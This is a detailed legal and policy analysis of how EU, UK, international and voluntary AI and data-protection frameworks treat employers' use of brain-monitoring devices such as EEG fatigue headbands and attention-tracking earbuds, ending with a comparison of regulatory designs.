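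Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A recital warns that "machine-brain interfaces" could make such manipulation easier, because they give more control over what a person perceives. The guidelines describe a game played with a brain-sensing headset that secretly gets players to reveal bank details. An employer that flashed journalists' names at a worker in EEG earbuds, to look for a P300 response, would be doing something similar. Ordinary fatigue monitoring isn't manipulation in this sense, because it records a driver's brain activity without trying to change the driver's decisions.

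### Duties that start in December 2027

The AI Act permits many other workplace systems but classifies them as high-risk, which brings extra duties. These include AI that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A dashboard that helps managers find "risk-prone operators" would probably be high-risk, though an alarm that only the driver hears might not be. Any stress monitor allowed under the ban's safety exception would also be high-risk, because it is an emotion recognition system.

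The maker of a high-risk headband would have to train and test its software on data that sufficiently represent the people who will wear the headband, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. SmartCap's buyers have had little such information, especially about differences between groups. The mine would have to tell drivers and their representatives before using the system, appoint a competent person to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months unless data protection law required otherwise. A driver seriously harmed by a decision involving the system could ask the mine to explain the system's role in it.

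These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, they will generally not apply to systems already on the market unless the maker significantly changes the design, so a mine could keep using an older headband for years without being covered.

The amendments also affect equipment that acts on a score, such as a haul truck that brakes when its driver nods off. The omnibus took machinery and its AI safety components out of the directly applicable high-risk rules (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*). The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the law on machinery.

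### What data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more to the mine's drivers today. It applies to employers of any size and protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It doesn't mention neural data, but a recording or a fatigue score is personal data if the employer can link it to a driver.

An employer needs a legal ground to process any personal data, and a further justification for "special categories" such as health data. An EEG recording that shows signs of epilepsy is health data. A single fatigue score is harder to classify, since healthy people get tired. But the Court of Justice held in 2022 that information can belong to a special category even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly. Six months of fatigue scores that point to sleep apnoea could therefore count as health data.

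The GDPR also treats biometric data as a special category, but only when an organisation processes it to identify someone uniquely. The mine's operator already knows who is driving, so the EEG recordings probably don't get the GDPR's extra protection on that basis, even though they are biometric data under the AI Act.

#### Why a signature rarely helps

Consent must be freely given, and the EU's data protection authorities accept it at work only in exceptional cases, when refusing has no bad consequences at all. In their example, a film crew wants to record in part of an office, and employees can validly consent to appear if those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. A driver who would lose her job for refusing brain monitoring can't validly consent to it.

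In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the same group of authorities considered a case very similar to the office's earbuds, in which a company gives its staff fitness trackers that record their heart rate and sleep. The authorities thought employees were extremely unlikely to be able to give valid consent to the employer seeing those data. They also rejected a version in which an outside firm passes on only overall figures, because an employer that knows other things about its staff could still pick out individuals, as Ana's manager could. Attention is less clearly a health matter than heart rate, so the office could try to argue that its case is different, but it would still have a problem with consent.

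#### The other grounds

The mine doesn't need consent if it has another ground, such as a legal obligation. EU safety law requires employers to protect workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work, and the mine would argue that it can't do so without knowing who is about to fall asleep. It could also rely on its "legitimate interests", provided the workers' interests and rights don't outweigh them.

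If the scores are health data, the mine also needs one of the further justifications. The most likely one covers processing that an employer needs to carry out its duties under employment law, if national law or a collective agreement authorises it and provides safeguards. Another covers occupational medicine, but it requires someone bound by professional secrecy to handle the data, so it would suit a company doctor better than a supervisor.

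All of these grounds require the monitoring to be necessary, which is harder to show when the evidence for headbands is weak. EU safety law also requires employers to tackle risks at their source, and to prefer measures that protect everyone over measures for individuals. A roster with fewer night shifts would meet both requirements. A driver could argue that the mine should improve the roster, and try reaction tests or cameras, before recording anyone's brain activity.

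The mine's choice of legal ground affects whether the driver can refuse. If the mine relies on legitimate interests, she can object, and it must stop unless it shows compelling reasons that override her interests. She has no such right if the mine relies on a legal obligation. So the rule against forced consent doesn't by itself let a driver keep the headband off, because it rules out only consent, the mine's easiest justification.

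The GDPR is stricter about how the mine uses the data. The mine can't reuse safety data for an incompatible purpose, such as ranking drivers for promotion, just by announcing the change. It must delete data it no longer needs, and it would almost certainly have to assess the risks in writing before it started monitoring. The regulation also limits when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A driver dismissed largely because of a fatigue score could make the same argument, even if a manager signed the dismissal letter.

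Countries can add more specific rules for employment. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a say over any technical device that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the council at a German mine rejected the headbands, the employer would have to negotiate or go to a conciliation board.

#### Changes that could weaken workers' data rights

A separate part of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, but it isn't law yet. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. The institute is clearly not neutral in this dispute, but two parts of the Commission's original text support its concern.

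The first would let organisations refuse a request for access to personal data if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. If a haul-truck driver asked for her scores to prepare for a dismissal hearing, the mine might call that an abuse.

The other provision would clarify that information isn't personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person. If the headband's seller couldn't match its serial numbers to names, it might be free to analyse the scores as it liked. The GDPR would still apply to the mine, because the mine could match the serial numbers to its drivers. Parliament and national governments may change both provisions before agreeing on a final text.

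### The rule for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive sets a broader ban for people who find jobs through apps, such as delivery riders. It forbids platforms from using automated systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, wherever the data comes from. The ban has no exception for safety or consent, and it also protects self-employed people.

"Psychological state" probably covers stress and quite possibly attention. A platform would argue that fatigue is physical, as the AI Act's recitals suggest, but the directive doesn't exclude fatigue, and mental fatigue is at least partly psychological.

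A directive generally takes effect through national laws, and countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. On that day the Commission was still urging countries to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The safeguards apply only to platform work, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), so a courier in Madrid may soon have a clearer right against brain monitoring than the mine's drivers, whom the directive doesn't cover.

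### Parliament's proposed ban

The European Parliament wants to close that gap. A committee draft from June 2025 would have barred employers from processing data about "neuro-surveillance", according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament committee recommends Commission to propose EU directive on algorithmic management*. The Parliament's resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, replaces that term with more precise wording. It calls for a ban on collecting, storing, selling or otherwise processing workers' "emotional, psychological or neurological states, cognitive activity or biometric data".

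This ban would cover the mine's fatigue scores and the office's attention scores, and would apply to job applicants. A neighbouring ban on reading private communications has an exception for legal obligations and vital interests, but this one does not. The resolution also says consent should not be a lawful basis for automated monitoring at work. It calls for protection against retaliation, and for labour inspectors with the expertise to check these systems.

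As drafted, the ban is probably too broad. It would stop a factory from using fingerprints to open a door. It could also prevent an employer from supplying a brain-controlled headset to an employee with ALS, a problem it shares with California's ban. Elsewhere the resolution supports assistive technology and says disabled workers should have the final say on whether it suits them, so blocking the headset was presumably unintended. A final law would need an exception for assistive technology.

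The resolution doesn't bind anyone. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal but can't introduce one itself, and it asked for an impact assessment first.

### The draft Quality Jobs Act

The Commission will answer in the Quality Jobs Act, a package on working conditions that President Ursula von der Leyen announced in 2025. When the Commission consulted unions and employers, it listed protection from "excessive monitoring" among its aims (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The consultation closed on 28 September 2026.

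In early December, Rapporteur, a newsletter from the Brussels news outlet Euractiv, reported on a draft, and two Russian outlets have summarised its report. According to CNews' *В Европе готовится закон о передаче работодателям данных о мозговой активности сотрудников* (2026), national governments could let employers process brain data with algorithmic management systems when this is necessary for specific and duly justified purposes. Говорит Москва's *В Евросоюзе предложили разрешить работодателям изучать мозг сотрудников* lists workers with disabilities and tracking fatigue, attention or stress among those purposes. Both say the text could still change before 15 December. They rely on the same newsletter, so the second doesn't corroborate the first.

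Both headlines present the draft as allowing employers to use brain data, which may be misleading. If governments have to grant permission, the draft presumably starts from a general prohibition, which EU law now lacks. The mine's drivers would therefore be better protected than they are today if their country granted no permissions. But if a country used every option, the office might gain a clear legal basis for monitoring attention, which it doesn't have now.

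Stress is an odd item to include on the list because the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions will still apply unless the new law also amends that act. The Commission's guidelines reject general stress monitoring. An employer could therefore have its government's permission to process stress data and still be fined for using the software that produced them.

Much also depends on how strictly "necessary" is interpreted. Most current products would pass if an employer only had to state an aim such as "managing fatigue", but few would if the employer had to show that the device works and that nothing less intrusive would be enough.

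Even a strong proposal would take years to help anyone. Parliament and national governments would have to agree on it, and if it were a directive, countries would then need time to pass their own laws.

### What unions and employers want

Unions have criticised the reported draft, according to Говорит Москва. The European Trade Union Confederation called for binding EU legislation on AI at work in its formal reply to the first consultation (ETUC, 2026). It had already complained that AI surveillance collects biometric and health data "often without genuine consent", and demanded a right for workers to challenge and overturn AI decisions (ETUC, 2025).

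In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) support a ban on intrusive surveillance but argue that privacy rules alone are not enough. An algorithmic management system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. They want employers to bargain with workers over the introduction and design of these systems, and to have a duty to suspend harmful ones. Under this approach, drivers whose brains are monitored could negotiate over who sees their fatigue scores and whether a tired driver gets a paid break, which the GDPR mostly leaves to the employer.

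Employers' groups have mainly opposed having new legislation at all. BusinessEurope (2026), the largest of them, asked for a thorough check of the act's effect on competitiveness and warned that, without one, the act could make the EU less attractive to investors. According to Erne (2026) in *Burnout*, employer federations wanted every reference to new EU legislation removed from a separate report that Parliament was preparing on burnout, which called for limits on algorithmic surveillance. The Commission has been divided too. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission set to prolong uncertainty on regulating AI in the workplace* that the social affairs commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, favoured binding rules and the digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, resisted them.

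Employers have a fair point about overlap, since two large laws already apply to the mine's headbands and part of one hasn't taken effect yet. But those laws don't make clear whether the mine can use the headbands. A short rule on brain data could be easier to follow than a necessity test whose result nobody can predict, though the reported draft might not provide one, because permissions could differ across up to 27 countries.

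### The mine and the office in the European Union

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Mine's fatigue scores | Office's attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, emotion ban | In force | Not covered | Disputed |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| GDPR | In force | Lawful only if necessary | Probably unlawful |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due | Not covered | Not covered |
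| Parliament's proposal | Not binding | Banned | Banned |
| Draft Quality Jobs Act, as reported | Due 15 December | Allowed if a government permits it | Allowed if a government permits it |

EU law does better than American state law on the first two of the five test questions. The GDPR covers everyone who works at either site, and it covers recordings, named scores and any average from which a manager could work out Ana's score.

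The third question is whether an employer can make consent a condition of the job. The mine can't, but this is less useful to drivers than it seems, because the mine can require the headband without consent if it proves that the monitoring is necessary. Proving that is still a real burden, and neither Colorado's safety exception nor California's expressly imposes it. The mine would have a reasonable case if drivers were still falling asleep after it had improved its rosters and tried cameras, but not if it had bought headbands before trying those measures.

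There is no single safety exception for the fourth question. As in Chile, an alarm followed by a paid break would be easier to defend than storing scores for six months. Using the scores for discipline would be even harder to defend, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

The office can't justify brain monitoring as a way to prevent accidents. Its interest in attention is commercial, and it can manage desk work in ordinary ways that are much less intrusive. It could probably still buy earbuds for staff who want them, if each wearer's data went only to their own account and the company received no staff averages.

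The driver and Ana can complain to a data protection authority for free, or go to court and seek compensation, including for distress. But the GDPR has no specific protection for a worker who refuses to wear a sensor. If the mine suspended the driver for refusing, she would have to rely on her country's employment law until a court or regulator decided whether the headband was necessary.

### The United Kingdom

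The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act's emotion ban. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on neurotechnology in 2023. The ICO expected employers to start using the technology for safety, productivity and recruitment within a few years. It warned of discrimination, particularly against neurodivergent people, if developers didn't test their systems on a wide enough range of users. It also noted that neural data isn't automatically a special category under UK law, so its protection depends on what it reveals and how an organisation uses it. A British driver's case would therefore depend on much the same questions of necessity as in the EU, but British office workers could not invoke a separate ban if their earbuds started scoring stress.

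## Do international and voluntary AI frameworks address coerced brain monitoring?

Some do, but none gives workers an enforceable right to refuse monitoring by their employers. UNESCO's Recommendation is the clearest. It says brain monitoring at work should be voluntary, but it only advises governments. General AI frameworks don't mention brain data. Some AI developers ban emotion recognition in their terms of use, but those terms bind only their customers.

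A treaty binds the countries that ratify it. If the mine dismissed a driver for refusing the headband, she would normally need a national law that carries out the treaty's duties. In the 46 member countries of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, she could also complain to the European Court of Human Rights that her country had failed to protect her private life. She would usually have to lose in the national courts first.

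A recommendation is a request to governments, so the mine wouldn't break the law just by ignoring it. The driver could still show it to a legislator or a union negotiator, and a judge might use it to interpret an existing law.

A developer's usage policy is part of its contract with customers. If the mine used a chatbot in a way the policy forbids, the driver could report it, and the developer could close the mine's account. She couldn't make the developer act, and closing the account wouldn't get her job back.

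### UNESCO's passages on work

UN News (2025) describes the Recommendation as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. UNESCO's constitution does require member states to submit each recommendation to their competent authorities within a year of the end of the conference session that adopted it, but those authorities don't have to act on it. For this Recommendation, the deadline was in November 2026.

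Smedley (2025), writing for the UK's UNESCO commission, says UNESCO's Recommendation warns against workplace uses that monitor productivity or profile employees, and stresses explicit consent and transparency. A booklet on the Recommendation from the British, Canadian and German UNESCO commissions says that use at work must be strictly voluntary and that employees must be able to opt in and out. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* says that, under the Recommendation, people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology or be subject to it.

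The mine's compulsory headbands would fail that standard. UNESCO does see safety benefits in monitoring truck drivers, but that is a reason to offer headbands, not to require them. The office's earbuds are voluntary, but they measure attention, so the warning about productivity monitoring could still apply.

The Recommendation is less clear about pressure short of compulsion, such as a bonus for workers who wear a device. It calls on governments to prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to use neurotechnology for enhancement, which would probably cover a bonus for wearing a device that stimulates the brain to sharpen concentration. But this may not cover a fatigue headband, because it only measures the brain.

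Horiuchi explains that the Recommendation asks governments to consider treating any data that allow inferences about mental states as sensitive. A fatigue estimate from a camera could therefore receive the same protection as one from EEG. The same passages address companies that require people to hand over data to get goods or services, which helps shoppers more than employees.

Horiuchi proposes a test that would suit employees better, namely whether refusal would predictably cause substantial disadvantage because someone controls an important benefit and there is no equivalent alternative. Refusing the headband at the mine would meet that test unless drivers could take a reaction test instead and keep driving. Horiuchi wouldn't ban the headbands for that reason alone, but would require independent review, evidence that they work for this purpose, and oversight by a body such as a works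 council.

American workers may benefit least from the Recommendation, because the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

The strongest recent UN language on coercion concerns courts and police, not employers. In a report dated August 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that countries prohibit compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in the administration of justice, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). The General Assembly had asked for a report on justice systems, so Guterres had little reason to cover workplaces. The report also warns that recordings from gaming or wellness devices could become evidence in court, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). So, presumably, could EEG recordings that a mine stores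 from its drivers, for example after a fatal crash.

### The OECD's focus on health

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first international standard on neurotechnology in December 2019. Under one of the standard's nine principles, governments and companies should explain how they use personal brain data, give people choices about sharing and deleting it, and promote policies against discrimination, including in employment.

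That could help a job applicant rejected because of signs of epilepsy, but it does little for a healthy driver who doesn't want to wear a headband.

The reason may be the standard's scope, which the OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024) describes as health-related neurotechnology. An October 2026 OECD paper is broader, with advice on protecting brain data in both research and commerce, according to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*. National data protection officials helped to develop the paper, which may make regulators more likely to use it, but it doesn't bind employers either.

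### The Council of Europe's changing draft

The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, dates from 1981 and binds the countries that have joined it. A modernised version, Convention 108+, needs 38 ratifications to take effect and had 34 in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *50th Plenary Meeting Abridged Report* (2026). The treaty's committee has been writing guidelines on how the new version applies to neural data. The guidelines would interpret the treaty without adding duties to it.

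The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025), an early version, dealt directly with work. It repeated the treaty's official explanation that consent isn't valid if a person can't refuse or withdraw it "without prejudice". It also named employment as a setting where unequal power can make consent unsuitable. Those words were in square brackets, which usually means that negotiators haven't agreed on them.

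An employer could still have relied on a legal duty to ensure occupational safety, but only if the law defined that duty clearly and the monitoring was necessary and proportionate. Anyone buying neurotechnology would also have had to test its accuracy first, a condition few buyers of headbands could easily meet with the evidence available. Workers would have had rights to see and correct their data, complain to a regulator and seek compensation.

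However, the draft contradicted itself. One passage accepted occupational safety as a reason for processing neural data, but another allowed inferences about mental states only in scientific or medical research, with fully anonymised data. Read literally, the second passage would ban a fatigue alarm, because the alarm has to identify the driver.

The next version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026), dropped the passages on employment. It kept a more general sentence, also in brackets, about preventing coercive uses where power is unequal. Its recommendations address lawmakers, regulators and the companies that make or supply the technology, but not employers as such. It still asks countries to provide remedies in and out of court.

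The committee could restore the passages on work. In June 2026 it asked its staff to prepare another text that took account of every version it had discussed, and planned to adopt the guidelines at a meeting on 18–20 November. It is unclear whether the committee adopted them then.

Older texts that don't mention brains address employers more directly. Sosa Navarro discusses a 2015 Council of Europe recommendation against systems whose direct and main purpose is to monitor employees' activity and behaviour. Under the recommendation, employers may introduce a system that also monitors staff if it has another legitimate purpose, but they should first inform employees and consult their representatives. The office's attention tracking would probably fail the main-purpose test, while the mine's operator would argue that its system is mainly meant to prevent crashes.

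The International Labour Organization's 1997 code of practice on workers' personal data similarly permits continuous monitoring only for health and safety or to protect property, and it bars workers from waiving their privacy rights. The code isn't binding, and it doesn't give a driver a way to dispute the mine's safety argument.

### General AI frameworks

The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It doesn't mention brain data or set rules for monitoring employees, but it requires countries to protect privacy and individual autonomy when people develop or use AI, and to provide remedies for human rights violations. The treaty applies directly to public authorities but gives countries more freedom in how they address risks from private companies, so a driver at a state-owned mine might have a stronger argument than one at a private mine. A committee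 that began work in January 2026 oversees the treaty, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*.

Under the OECD AI Principles, updated in 2024, organisations should respect privacy, autonomy and internationally recognised labour rights. The principles also call for governments to promote responsible use of AI at work, and for people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge its output. A driver could cite them to dispute a wrong fatigue score, but they don't address whether she may refuse to be scored at all.

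The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, is a voluntary method for finding and reducing risks. It recommends that organisations document how well a system works outside the conditions in which its developers built it, and let affected people report problems and appeal results. A mine that followed this advice would have to consider how much accuracy drops when the system is used on new drivers. But each organisation decides how much risk to accept, and the framework doesn't stop the mine from making headbands compulsory.

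ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires organisations that adopt it to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate covers its system for managing AI, not whether a headband detects fatigue accurately. The mine could identify coercion as a risk, record its reasons for accepting it and still pass the audit.

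### AI developers' own rules

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to infer people's emotions at work, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. This rule closely follows the ban in the EU's AI Act, but also applies to customers outside the EU. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids emotion recognition in any setting, with a similar exception, and separately forbids tracking someone's emotional state without consent.

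Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI forbids customers from monitoring people without their consent. It also forbids them from making automated decisions, including in employment, that seriously harm someone's rights without human supervision. The policy doesn't single out emotions.

None of these versions mentions brain data, and the companies may have changed them since. The emotion bans, like the EU's, don't cover fatigue. The rules that depend on consent don't address an employee who agrees only to keep her job.

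These policies would rarely affect a headband because they apply only to people who use the developer's products. SmartCap Technologies, for example, trained its own neural networks. A policy is more likely to matter if a manager gives a chatbot six months of fatigue scores and asks which drivers to dismiss, but the developer would have to notice the request to enforce the policy.

The same companies also publish frontier safety frameworks, which cover catastrophic risks from their most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework didn't mention brain data. Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation, but this refers to changing people's beliefs and behaviour rather than measuring their tiredness. The omission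 fits the frameworks' focus on catastrophic risks, so it isn't evidence that the companies approve of brain monitoring.

The table applies the five test questions to the main texts.

| Text | Does it cover workers? | Does it cover brain data? | Can consent be a condition of the job? | What does it say about safety? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2025 | Yes | Yes, and other data that reveal mental states | No, use should be voluntary | Sees benefits for drivers | Nobody, unless a country passes a law |
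| OECD neurotechnology standard, 2019 | Only on discrimination | Yes | Not addressed | No workplace rule | Nobody, unless a country passes a law |
| Council of Europe draft, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | No, consent would be invalid | Allows monitoring that safety law requires, with safeguards | Regulators and courts, through national law |
| Council of Europe draft, February 2026 | No specific rule | Yes | Only a general warning about coercion | No workplace rule | Regulators and courts, through national law |
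| Council of Europe AI treaty | Only as people AI affects | Not mentioned | Not addressed | No workplace rule | Regulators and courts, through national law |
| OECD AI Principles | Yes, in general terms | Not mentioned | Not addressed | Supports using AI to make work safer | Nobody, unless a country passes a law |
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Only as people AI affects | Not mentioned | Not addressed | The organisation weighs the risks | Nobody for NIST; auditors can withhold an ISO certificate |
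| Developers' usage policies | OpenAI and Google mention work | Not mentioned | Not addressed | OpenAI and Anthropic exempt safety from their emotion bans | The developer |

### Do soft rules change anything?

The best argument for soft rules is that governments can agree on them before they are ready to pass laws. Many UNESCO members have no law on neural data, and their legislators can borrow the Recommendation's definitions and limits. Inside Privacy suggests that regulators could also cite the Recommendation when they enforce existing privacy laws.

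Voluntary AI principles have had some influence on governments. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics partly inspired the EU's AI Act, according to Inside Privacy. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that several countries have adopted UNESCO's AI principles, and that Latin American and Caribbean governments expressly endorsed them in the Santiago Declaration. The AI Act is better evidence of this influence because it carries large fines, whereas endorsing principles is easy.

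Voluntary standards can also have legal effect. Colorado's first AI act would have given a defence to some companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but legislators replaced the act before it took effect. Texas passed an AI act in 2025 with a similar defence based on NIST's guidance. These defences protect companies that manage their risks, so they may help employers more than workers.

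There is less evidence that the texts on neurotechnology have changed anything. France turned the OECD's principles into a voluntary charter in 2022. Three years later, the European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) said that "significant gaps and grey areas" remain despite existing regulations and recommendations. *SENSE* (2026), which describes software that turns EEG into speech, recommends explicit opt-in consent and processing data on the device, and says this follows UNESCO's Recommendation. The researchers used an existing public dataset, so the advice placed little burden on them. Chile and Colorado passed their laws before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation. No employer is known to have changed a brain-monitoring programme because of any of these texts.

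Critics can also argue that soft rules do harm. The mine could advertise that it supports UNESCO's principles while keeping its headbands compulsory, and nobody would be responsible for checking. A government could point to its vote for the Recommendation as a reason not to pass a law.

Even without government action, a union could copy the requirement that brain monitoring be strictly voluntary into a collective agreement, along with a ban on penalties for opting out. In many countries, the union or the driver could then enforce those terms against the mine.

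## Should the law restrict the brain signal, the inference or the employer's use?

Limiting how employers use estimates of workers' mental states would probably protect workers best, because the limit would apply whichever sensor produced the estimate. But brain recordings can reveal much more than fatigue, so there is also a good case for extra limits on storing them.

Legislators can choose between three designs. A signal rule protects data because they come from the nervous system. An inference rule covers conclusions about people's mental states, whatever data those conclusions come from. A use rule bans certain employer practices, such as dismissing someone over a score, regardless of the data and even if the worker consents. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) describes bills in American states that would put neural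 data into consumer, health, genetic privacy or employment law. Some cover information derived from non-neural data, while others exclude it.

### One driver, three sensors

Suppose the mine can estimate the same driver's fatigue in three ways. An EEG headband records her brain waves. A camera measures how long her eyelids stay closed. Software in the truck analyses her steering, because drowsy drivers often hold the wheel still for too long and then correct sharply. In each case, her supervisor sees a fatigue level of 4 and suspends her.

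| Design | EEG headband | Eyelid camera | Steering pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal rule for neural data | Covered | Usually not covered | Usually not covered |
| Inference rule for emotions only | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Inference rule for mental states, using data from the body | Covered if fatigue is a mental state | Covered if fatigue is a mental state | Unclear |
| Inference rule for mental states, using any data | Covered if fatigue is a mental state | Covered if fatigue is a mental state | Covered if fatigue is a mental state |
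| Use rule against suspending people over fatigue scores | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Under the signal rule, her protection depends on which equipment the mine bought. The mine could avoid the rule by replacing the headband with a camera, and she would still lose her shifts.

A rule that restricts the inference avoids that problem, but it has to list the mental states it covers, and fatigue is a borderline case. For this reason, the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work covers none of the three systems.

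The use rule covers all three, but only when the supervisor acts on the score. Until then, the mine could record the worker's brain signals and keep the results. A law that applies only to employers isn't necessarily a pure use rule. California's AB 1883 regulates employers, but its ban on collecting neural data depends on the signal, so it doesn't cover the camera or the steering software.

### How much of the body counts as neural?

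*The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), an analysis for the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains why rules on the signal are hard to draft. The peripheral nervous system is involved in almost everything the body does. If a law covers all data from its activity, then typing, moving a mouse, wearing a smartwatch or steering a truck could technically produce neural data.

Legislators in California and Montana have tried to narrow the definition by excluding non-neural information, which keeps ordinary keyboards out of the law. But Victory points out that heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech together may reveal at least as much about someone's emotions as a direct neural recording.

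Montana's exclusion for the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity may also remove protection from data its legislators meant to protect. An fNIRS headband detects one such effect, changes in blood oxygen, so the exclusion, read literally, could cover the headband's data as well as a heart-rate monitor's.

Other ways of narrowing the definition also have problems. Connecticut covers only the central nervous system, but Victory doubts that anyone can cleanly separate central from peripheral nervous system data. Colorado's identification condition may leave very little covered, because companies don't usually use neural data to identify people. Montana added neural data to a genetic privacy act whose duties apply to organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. A headband company that does neither may not be covered.

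An ordinary smartwatch probably falls outside most of these definitions because it measures the pulse, not the nerves. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) says the definitions exclude inferences from heart rate and facial expressions. A muscle-sensing wristband comes closer to meeting them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) concludes that coverage of smartwatches, earbuds and these wristbands often depends on unresolved definitions.

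### The case for "cognitive biometrics"

Magee and colleagues propose a wider category, cognitive biometric data. It includes neural data and other data from biometric devices and body sensors that someone could process to infer mental states. It would cover data from the eyelid camera as well as the headband. Whether it would cover steering data is less clear, because the sensor is on the truck rather than the driver.

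Colorado's legislators justified protecting neural data by saying that it can reveal health, emotions and mental states. Magee and colleagues' main argument is that singling out neural data is inconsistent, because eye tracking can reveal the same things. They also reviewed the privacy policies of 17 companies that make BCIs, fitness wearables, or virtual- and augmented-reality headsets. All the BCI and fitness companies said they collected cognitive biometric data in at least some circumstances.

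One objection is that the category is too broad. Magee and colleagues answer that laws on identifying people by their bodies face similar uncertainty, and that regulators can issue guidance on unclear cases. That is reasonable for eye trackers, but the words "could process" are still a problem because they could cover a security camera that records faces, even if nobody ever runs software to analyse those faces for fatigue.

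The proposal's safeguards, which include opt-in consent, limits on how data is used, rights to see and correct it, and security, also suit consumers better than employees. A driver who must consent to keep her job needs stronger protection. Still, the idea may influence American law. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, lists a committee on mental privacy, cognitive biometrics and neural data on its *Study Committees* page.

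### Horiuchi's source-neutral proposal

Horiuchi's August 2026 proposal tries to avoid that breadth by regulating a conclusion about a person instead of a type of data. It applies when three conditions are met:

1. Technology produces or shapes an output, such as a score, ranking or alert, or someone has set it up to do so.
2. Someone presents or uses the output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, pays attention or makes decisions.
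3. Someone could reasonably link the output to an identifiable person.

The security camera would not be covered unless someone set it up to make such inferences. The output doesn't have to be accurate to be covered, so a driver could challenge a fatigue score without accepting that it measures anything real. But Horiuchi excludes physiological measures that merely correlate with a mental characteristic, so the mine could argue that sleepiness is physical and the score is therefore excluded. The driver's best answer would be that the mine uses the score to judge whether she is alert.

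Duties then apply at three stages: collecting the data, producing the conclusion and using it. Complying at one stage doesn't excuse a breach at an earlier one. If the mine secretly analysed a driver's steering, getting her consent before using the score wouldn't excuse that.

Seven questions determine how strict the duties are. The answers below are for the mine's compulsory headbands.

| Question | Answer at the mine | Effect of a yes |
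|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the three conditions apply? | Probably | The proposal applies |
| 2. Does the system automatically intervene in someone's body, treatment, communication or important choices without valid consent? | No, an ordinary safety alert doesn't count | Presumptive ban |
| 3. Is any stage hidden from the person? | Not if the mine explains it fully | Counts towards a ban |
| 4. Does the output affect a major decision, such as one about employment? | Yes, if it can lead to suspension or dismissal | Tier 3 |
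| 5. Would refusing cause serious disadvantage, with no equivalent alternative? | Yes | Tier 3, and counts towards a ban |
| 6. Is there a special risk, such as an implant or continuous monitoring? | Yes | At least tier 2 |
| 7. Could an error in an intervention cause serious harm that is hard to reverse? | Arguably, if a driver relies on an alarm that fails | At least tier 3 |

Tier 1 requires basic explanations, notice and a way to delete data. Tier 2 adds evidence of accuracy for different groups, explicit permission that people renew, and a way to pause the monitoring. Tier 3 adds independent review, validation for the actual use, and review by a person who can reject the score. The mine would also have to accept oversight by a body such as a works council and, where feasible, offer an equivalent alternative that doesn't infer mental states.

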